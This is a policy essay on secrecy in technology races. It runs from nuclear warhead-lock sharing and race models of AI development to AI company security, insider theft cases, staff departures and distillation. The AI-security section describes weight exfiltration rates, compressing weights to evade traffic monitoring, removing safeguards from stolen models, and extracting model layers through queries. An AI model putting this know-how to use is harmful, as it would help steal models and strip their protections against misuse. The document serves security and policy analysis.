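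The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that whether a state shares safety technology with a rival depends on how complicated the technology is, as well as on whether the state wants the rival to be safe. If a device is simple, the rival's engineers may only need to hear the idea to build their own version, and nobody has to reveal a weapon's design. A more complicated system requires tacit knowledge, so specialists from both countries have to work together for some time. They then risk revealing how their weapons work, and each side has to trust the other's motives.

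Later locks were complicated because designers built them deep into the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them. A country supplying one to a rival would need to know a lot about the rival's bomb or reveal a lot about its own. The rival would also worry that the lock might contain a hidden way for the supplier to disable its weapons. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment for guarding its arsenal, but did not share its own most advanced locks, and Pakistani officials would have been suspicious of them.

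When American officials secretly helped France in the 1970s, they limited what they revealed. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Richard Ullman, who revealed the arrangement in 1989, called it negative guidance. It kept American designs from the French, but a yes or no from an expert can save years of work. The Nth Country Experiment was meant to exclude hints of this kind.

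Cooperation with China depended heavily on personal contact. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls that China came late to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s on topics such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material. China was also interested in warhead locks, but the United States declined to share them. The exchanges ended within a few years, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Ending them did not recover anything China may have taken, and American specialists lost their best view of how China protected its own material.

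Some contact later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center near Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since ended official cooperation in the field. Experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case of the warhead locks to artificial intelligence. RAND argues that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer in its own interest, and that specialists who already know one another can cooperate sooner when they need to. But a method that makes an AI system more reliable may also make it more capable, so RAND considers it safer to discuss how to manage risks and report incidents than to share technical work. This avoids passing on methods that could make a rival's systems more capable, but it also withholds the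 kind of help that, by Ding's argument, a rival would probably find hardest to develop alone.

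## Race models: when secrecy makes a race safer

Two kinds of information can leak in a race: methods and news of progress. A leak of methods brings the follower closer to the leader, as when Klaus Fuchs told Moscow how to build a plutonium bomb. News of progress reveals how far a rival has come, which may change how hard the two sides race but doesn't itself move either one ahead. In 1961, for example, American intelligence told Washington that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, not the hundreds that the US Air Force had feared.

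News about a rival's progress can lead a country to race or to hold back. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support uranium research, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Flyorov learned from the silence of the American journals that the Americans had started work on a bomb, though not how to design one, and he urged Stalin to start too.

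Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of technology races. The models show which assumptions the case for secrecy depends on, but they can't predict what a particular government or company will do.

### How a lead buys safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

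A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e) × s to it, where s is the leader's safety level. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. Overtaking pays if:

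s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ / e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. If it were any more careful, it would lose.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.4 from losing or almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake. A leak of methods that cut the lead to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety level to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent. This is the main argument for keeping methods secret in a race. But if the teams reduced their enmity to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for the leader to choose complete safety. Armstrong and his coauthors suggest joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce enmity. Sharing discoveries may shorten the lead, so a leader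 has to judge which effect is larger.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, everyone knows everyone's. With full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

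| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 53% |

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's gains little by cutting precautions slightly, because the rival could be so far ahead or behind that the cut would make no difference. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. If both teams know they are nearly level, a small cut in precautions can decide the race, so the leader has to give up most of its precautions to stay ahead.

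Complete ignorance is an odd condition, since teams usually know something about themselves. Armstrong and his coauthors thought AI research in 2013 came close to it, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that now sell competing models and publish test scores know much more.

Knowing less about rivals does not always help, even in this model. If both the enmity and the maximum capability are 0.5, precautions slow a team a lot compared with any difference in skill. Two teams then have a 78 percent chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and 67 percent if both know everything. Nearly every team in such a race is weak enough to gamble, but a leader that can see a clear gap behind it can be more careful without falling behind.

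Leaked methods can also do harm by bringing a third team into the race. The last column of the table shows that this raises the chance of disaster in all three conditions, even if the original leader stays just as far ahead of the original follower. More competitors can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. But this exception requires a strong newcomer, and a team that needed leaked methods to enter is probably not one.

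### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replaced this certainty with a chance. They modeled two states, and if one is ahead by d after subtracting the cost of its precautions, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its lead. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time if m is 5 and 98 percent of the time if m is 20.

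More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting a precaution is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and his coauthors agree with Armstrong that states that know nobody's capability are never worse off than states that know only their own, but they disagree with him about what happens when states also learn each other's. Some states discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and race harder. The second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In one simulation, openness about capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m, the measure of decisiveness, was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher.

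This suggests that rivals should be open about their progress early in a new field, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more guarded near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 American planners could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb. This advice is hard to follow because rivals may disagree about how close the end is, and a state that has been open for years can't easily make others forget where it stood.

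Their historical cases fit the model less well than they suggest. In the missile race, the United States believed it was behind, built quickly, and by 1961 had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This is good evidence that ignorance of a rival's weakness can speed up a race, but building many missiles is not the same as skimping on safety. They also credit South Africa's secrecy about its nuclear weapons with preventing a race, although South Africa had no close competitor.

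An extension of the model in which the loser also carries out dangerous tests is more useful for thinking about leaks. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. When enmity is complete and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, giving the loser's precautions the same weight as the winner's can halve the safety level both choose. Stolen methods could have this effect by letting a state that will never win run risky experiments of its own.

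### Noticing that a rival has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favor a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how quickly each firm would have to learn that the other had stopped.

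In the model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each further step raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when its rival stops, neither goes beyond the point where it would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

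If the news takes time, the firm that stops first loses ground, and its rival's work continues to endanger both of them. When the delay is long enough, each firm may do best to race forever because it expects the other to do so, and disaster is then certain. (There are still other equilibria, or stable patterns of behavior, in which both stop.) In a simple version of the model, racing forever can sustain itself only if the average delay is longer than:

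(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

Here λ is the yearly hazard rate of disaster while the race continues, r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast a rival's progress lowers it. With the paper's example values of λ = 1, r = 0.1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and time in years, the limit is 15 years. If λ is 0.6 instead, the limit falls to 7 years. When a technology is more dangerous, racing is worth less to firms, so they can tolerate slower news about it.

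These limits assume that each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. With the same example values, two willing firms can still both stop at the outset, provided that news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach them. If news travels somewhat faster, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop. Once the average delay falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile again, because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo an agreement to stop, while a larger improvement would preserve it.

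In *Racing to Ruin* a firm cannot slow down and speed up again, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) firms can change speed at any time. The second paper was published in September, after Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". In its model, safety research advances at a fixed share g of the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. Firms that pace themselves advance together at the speed of safety research.

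When the hazard rate is constant for any firm ahead of safety research, the outcome depends on two limits:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because either firm gains by racing.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing can last, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the limits, either racing or pacing can be self-sustaining. With invented values of 1 for α, 0.9 for β and 0.5 for g, the limits are hazard rates of 0.05 and 0.5 a year. Over most of this range, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race if each expects the other to.

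Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new models for a while before releasing them. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, it has a lead that the rival can't close. If firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year and the hazard rate is 0.1, pacing is possible under the invented values above only if rivals can see each other's internal progress within about eight months. At a hazard rate of 0.3, the limit rises to about 3.4 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could help rivals see this progress sooner.

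Both of these papers give reasons for openness about progress, while *Racing to the Precipice* mostly warns against it. Much of the difference comes from whether racers can respond to what they learn about each other. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and can't change them later, so seeing a close rival only makes them take fewer. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, but only if they can see what it does. Openness about progress is therefore more likely to help while rivals still have time to respond to each other, and more likely to do harm near the end of the race, when they don't. None of these models gives a reason to publish the methods themselves.

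### What inspectors learn besides progress

An agreement to slow down needs some way to check that everyone keeps it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this need for monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. The same information can give the other side a military advantage by revealing other capabilities or targets, according to *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar by Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman's main model covers agreements in which only one side might arm, but they get the same main results in an appendix where both may do so.

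Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state, which would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. The state will comply only if inspectors would catch cheating at least 40 percent of the time. It will accept inspections that thorough if they would reveal secrets worth 8, but refuse them if the secrets are worth 12, even though it would have kept its promise. Its rival can't distinguish this refusal from a plan to cheat.

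In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as spying. In 1963 the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect most explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's soil. Suspicion of inspectors is sometimes justified. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

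The trade-off is probably worse for AI than for missiles. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing how the missiles work, but an evaluator who wants to know how advanced an unreleased model is may have to see how the company trained it. The evaluator then becomes another insider who could leak, and one who works at several companies could carry methods between them. Civilian uses make inspection harder still. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states may want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. The same computers can serve both, so an inspector could not tell what they are for by counting them.

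One partial solution is to let evaluators report only a few agreed results, such as whether a model passed a certain level on a test. Rivals learn about progress without learning methods. The evaluator still needs enough access to know that the company tested its best model. Even a bare result can help a follower by showing that the leader's approach worked, just as the American scientists' yes-or-no answers helped France.

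### Methods that help the defense

We have assumed so far that a method only makes its owner faster. But some methods mainly help people prevent harm, and keeping those secret may make a race more dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out how to judge whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more.

Publication does little for an attacker who would have found the same thing anyway or can't use it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. In a race, a leak may therefore help a competitor further back more than the closest rival, who would soon have rediscovered the method. A leader that watches only the closest rival could miss the benefit to others.

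How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the danger, whether a good fix exists and how easily the fix spreads. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to its customers automatically, so reporting the flaw usually helps. Locks are harder to fix, however. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and the lock it opens. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Nuclear knowledge favors attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help defenders build bunkers.

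Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI exploit weaknesses that, like those in physical locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of trusting a voice they know, which no software update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more often in AI research than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a finding might still be worth publishing even if doing so harms security.

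Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same result. If every laboratory reasons this way, they all publish. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a journal or a professional body, which can influence many laboratories at once. It is less helpful to a laboratory whose competitors ignore it, because silence then keeps the result secret only until one of them publishes, a problem Joliot-Curie faced in 1939.

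Suppose that, in Armstrong's model, a purely protective method halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. With full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 can then raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.6 whether or not the follower also has the method, so the leader seems to have no reason to share it. But in Emery-Xu's model, luck sometimes lets the follower win. Everyone's safety then depends on the follower's precautions, which sharing the method could improve. It is difficult, however, to find a safety method that does not also make the follower's systems more capable, as RAND warned about technical work with China.

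### Will the leader spend its lead on safety?

The argument for protecting the leader's methods depends on the leader using the extra time to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader does this because the model gives a team no other use for a lead. A real company could instead release its product sooner, win more customers or try to get further ahead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm whose rival never begins developing the technology keeps advancing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk to itself. In one example, where better technology lowers production costs, that firm stops at 0.511 on the model's scale of technology, while the limit for two competing firms is 0.588. Removing the competition in that example would therefore prevent at most about an eighth of the advance. In other examples, rivalry accounts for much more of it.

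In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader may slow down if safety research is close behind. If that research is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue during the wait. A longer lead can also make slowing down less attractive, because the leader has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a longer lead never makes the leader less careful.

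Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and acknowledge that firms which also cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down. A government or a public-spirited company might therefore behave better than the firms in their model, but the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, so the United States had a much longer lead than it had thought. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the project did not slow down.

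The value of secrecy thus depends on what share of its lead the leader spends on safety. Suppose a company is two years ahead and a leak would cut this to one. The leak removes a year of safety work if the company would have spent its whole lead on safety, but only about five weeks if it would have spent a tenth. A company that asks others to help protect its methods should therefore be able to show how it is using its lead, especially since a lead in AI may last only months.

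### When insiders carry methods to a reckless rival

Armstrong's follower at least cares about the risk of disaster, and it gives up if overtaking would be too dangerous. Suppose instead that it takes no precautions whatever happens. Its score is then simply its capability, and the leader can win only by keeping its own safety below Δ, however low the enmity. The chances of disaster change as follows:

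| Leader's lead | Follower that weighs the risk (enmity 0.5) | Follower that takes no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

A leader with a reckless rival has to be less careful itself. Whether a leak then adds more or less risk than it would with a rival that weighs the risk depends on the length of the lead. If an insider takes the methods to the rival and cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises by 20 percentage points if the rival is reckless and by 40 if it weighs the risk. The rise is smaller with the reckless rival because that race was already dangerous. If the leak cuts the lead from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance rises from 20 to 50 percent with a reckless rival but stays the same with one that weighs the risk, because the leader can still choose complete safety.

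The same model applies to the choice facing the twenty engineers. Suppose their lead is 0.3, the rival is reckless, and the race will last two years. If they hire 180 more people, precautions would slow them half as much, which lowers the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 40 percent if nobody leaks. A leak during the race wipes out the lead and makes disaster certain.

At Grimes's highest leak rate, 200 people have about a 9 percent chance of leaking in two years. The overall chance of disaster is then about 46 percent, so hiring is clearly better. But Grimes studied people who exposed scandals, and an engineer is much more likely to take a job with a competitor than to expose a scandal. If each person has a 1 in 500 chance per year of taking the methods to the rival, which is not a high rate in a field where people often change employers, the 200 have a 55 percent chance of leaking within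 two years. At that rate, hiring them slightly raises the chance of disaster, from 72 to 73 percent.

An evaluator can tell a rival how far the leader has come without revealing how it got there, but a senior engineer who defects can reveal both. The rival then gets closer and knows how close it is, which is the most dangerous combination in Armstrong's model when enmity is high. An agreement to disclose progress but keep methods secret therefore works only while the insiders who know the methods stay loyal.

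Race models also leave out the harm insiders can do later, because they treat the contest as over once someone wins or everyone stops. If each of the 200 people still had a 1 in 500 chance of leaking each year, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least one leak within ten years. A leader that wins the race safely can still lose control of what it learned, unless it has permanently fixed the flaw by then.

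## AI companies: what departing staff, spies and copiers can take

A company leading an AI race can lose its lead in two main ways. Someone can copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model without paying to train it. Or someone can learn its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods it uses to design and train models. A company can guard its weights far better than its methods, because weights fill an enormous file, while a method may be short enough to explain in one conversation.

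### Files and ideas

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a two-terabyte file. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) points out that copying such a file is trivial for someone with unthrottled access, so a company can protect it by limiting how fast data may leave. Copying the file out would take under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but 23 days at one megabyte per second. A thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, but at the slower rate would still need almost six days, and staff watching the outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing.

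A page of notes on a training method has perhaps 2,000 characters, a billionth of the size of that file. No limit on outgoing data would stop someone from sending the page, and an engineer who understands the method can pass it on without notes.

Weights and methods are also useful to different thieves. Anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model and remove its safeguards against misuse, so weights are valuable even to criminals or a small state. But a model is soon outdated, and its weights reveal little about how to train a better one. A method is useless to someone without thousands of chips and skilled researchers, but a rival company that has both can use it in every later model it trains.

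Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* in 2024 that methods were the more urgent problem. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. Two years of exclusive methods would then be equivalent to ten times the computing power, and four years to a hundred times. He guessed that American export controls made computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, so a leak of one year's methods would cancel them out.

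Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would do China little good without the methods used to build it. He thought stolen weights would matter enormously once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could immediately use many copies to build its successor.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, led by Sella Nevo, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and gives companies a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

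| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

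Level 3 covers an employee who acts alone. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop, because the service can supply money, equipment and outside help. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require government help.

AI companies rarely say exactly how secure they are. According to Aschenbrenner, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders. It did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

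In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not verify the report and that neither company immediately replied. If the report is right, either company could probably fend off ordinary criminals, but a determined state could probably steal its weights. A company just below level 3 might not reliably stop one of its own engineers from stealing them either. RAND's scale concerns the security of weights, so an employee of a company at level 3 could still reveal a training method in conversation.

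### The Google engineer

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's custom chips and network cards, and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training AI. They did not include weights or training methods.

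While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card at Google's offices to make him appear to be at work.

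Google had network records that could have exposed Ding much earlier, but it did not search them until after he resigned. According to the 2024 indictment, the company questioned him in December 2023 about a later upload, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. After he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup. It then searched the records and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022. Ding had pasted the contents of files into a note-taking program and saved them as new documents, which helped him avoid detection.

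On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20. Those counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, and the judge found too little evidence of that intent or knowledge when he copied the files. Ding applied to a government talent program in Shanghai only in late 2023, months after the uploads charged in the case. An insider who takes documents first and finds a foreign sponsor later may therefore be hard to convict of espionage, and earlier spy cases suggest that many insiders' loyalties change gradually.

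Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and on September 1 sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that the judge also ordered two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (Associated Press, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

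Nobody has shown publicly that China gained much from the theft. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). But on October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the startup program MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

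The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announces the indictment of three engineers on similar charges. They are accused of conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other firms and of sending confidential data to unauthorized places, including Iran.

### A recorder in a conference room

In October 2026 prosecutors charged a second engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, with trying to record conversations. They allege that on September 28 he plugged an audio recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that staff found it two days later. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder's contents were encrypted, and by mid-October nobody had said publicly what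 was on it.

The authorities arrested Alfozan on October 9, three days before he was due to fly to Saudi Arabia on a one-way ticket. He is charged with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) notes that the complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both.

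CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes that filing, in which prosecutors say Alfozan often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. He allegedly agreed, but said he would wait until his OpenAI stock vested. He earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million stock grant on joining. Companies use delayed stock to keep staff from leaving, but if the allegations are true, here it also gave a hostile insider a reason to stay.

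Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". According to Metz and Mekelburg, in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, prosecutors pointed to several electronic devices in his home, but his lawyers said these monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. A magistrate judge questioned the Saudi consulate's offer to pay his entire bond, and on October 19 ordered him held without bail. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

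Strict limits on access to weights would not have stopped such a recorder. Prosecutors say that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress and relations with governments. A single recording could reveal how far a company has come and how it got there. Race models suggest that this combination is the most dangerous one between hostile, closely matched rivals.

### Leaving for a competitor

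Researchers can take what they know to a rival without stealing any documents. Eight Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a 2017 paper. All eight later left the company, though one has since returned. Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, then left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had already left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

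Many employers outside California use noncompete clauses, which bar departing staff from working for a competitor for some time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has also covered contracts signed in other states. California's courts also do not let an employer block a new job just because the employee could hardly avoid using what they know.

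A former employee is still not allowed to take trade secrets, but this rule is much easier to enforce for files than for memories. Someone who spent a year on a failed approach will steer a new employer away from it. His old company would struggle to prove he disclosed anything, because the only sign is that the rival never tried that approach.

Lawsuits therefore tend to focus on documents. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, and then OpenAI, over secrets that departing staff had allegedly taken. A judge dismissed the first version of the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because hiring someone who has taken files is not enough to make a company liable, and xAI had not adequately alleged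 wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. She let xAI file a revised version.

Aschenbrenner thinks that secrets are defensible because only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a given breakthrough. If 30 people know them and each has a 5 percent chance of moving to a competitor in a given year, the chance that at least one moves that year is 79 percent. With 200 people, it is practically certain. Compartments and background checks barely affect this chance, because it comes from ordinary job changes by people the company was right to trust.

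Paying people to wait works better. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind put some departing staff in Britain, where noncompete clauses can be valid, on paid leave for up to a year before they could join a competitor. Many methods in the field spread within a year, so what these people know may be worth little by the time they start. But noncompete clauses also hold back people who want to leave a careless company for a careful one. And economists have long credited California's ban on them with helping Silicon Valley grow, because good ideas moved quickly between firms.

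### Copying from outside

A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals study it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model imitates the original's behavior but can have a different design and completely different weights, so AI Frontiers is not quite accurate in describing distillation as partly reconstructing the original's weights.

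In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. These claims come from a competitor, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Even if the numbers are right, distillation replaces only part of the work. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model. Good answers are much more useful for training than random web pages, so a copier can cheaply acquire skills that cost the original developer a great deal. But the copier still has to build a capable model first, which takes chips and engineers.

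In 2024 a team including researchers from Google DeepMind also recovered a small part of the weights themselves, extracting the final layer of two small OpenAI models with ordinary queries that cost less than $20. OpenAI then changed its service to make this harder. Nevo told AI Frontiers that nobody yet knows how to put an AI system online and be sure that users can't extract sensitive information from it. He contrasted this with encryption, where decades of testing have shown that a key can sign or decrypt messages 100 million times without being revealed.

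Rivals can also rediscover a method after seeing that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for success, but kept the details secret. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each published a method that produced similar results.

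OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled its models. Some copying is possible, but OpenAI hid its models' reasoning, which would have made this harder, and two companies published working methods within days of each other. Rediscovery probably explains much of what happened. Every competitor had learned from OpenAI's announcement that this line of research was worth funding, much as physicists in 1939 learned from the news of fission where to look. After the two papers came out, laboratories everywhere could use the methods without stealing or rediscovering them.

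### How far behind the copies are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models had open weights, meaning anyone could download them, while the leading American ones were closed. The figure therefore also roughly indicates how far open models lag behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that open models from all countries lagged by an average of about three months.

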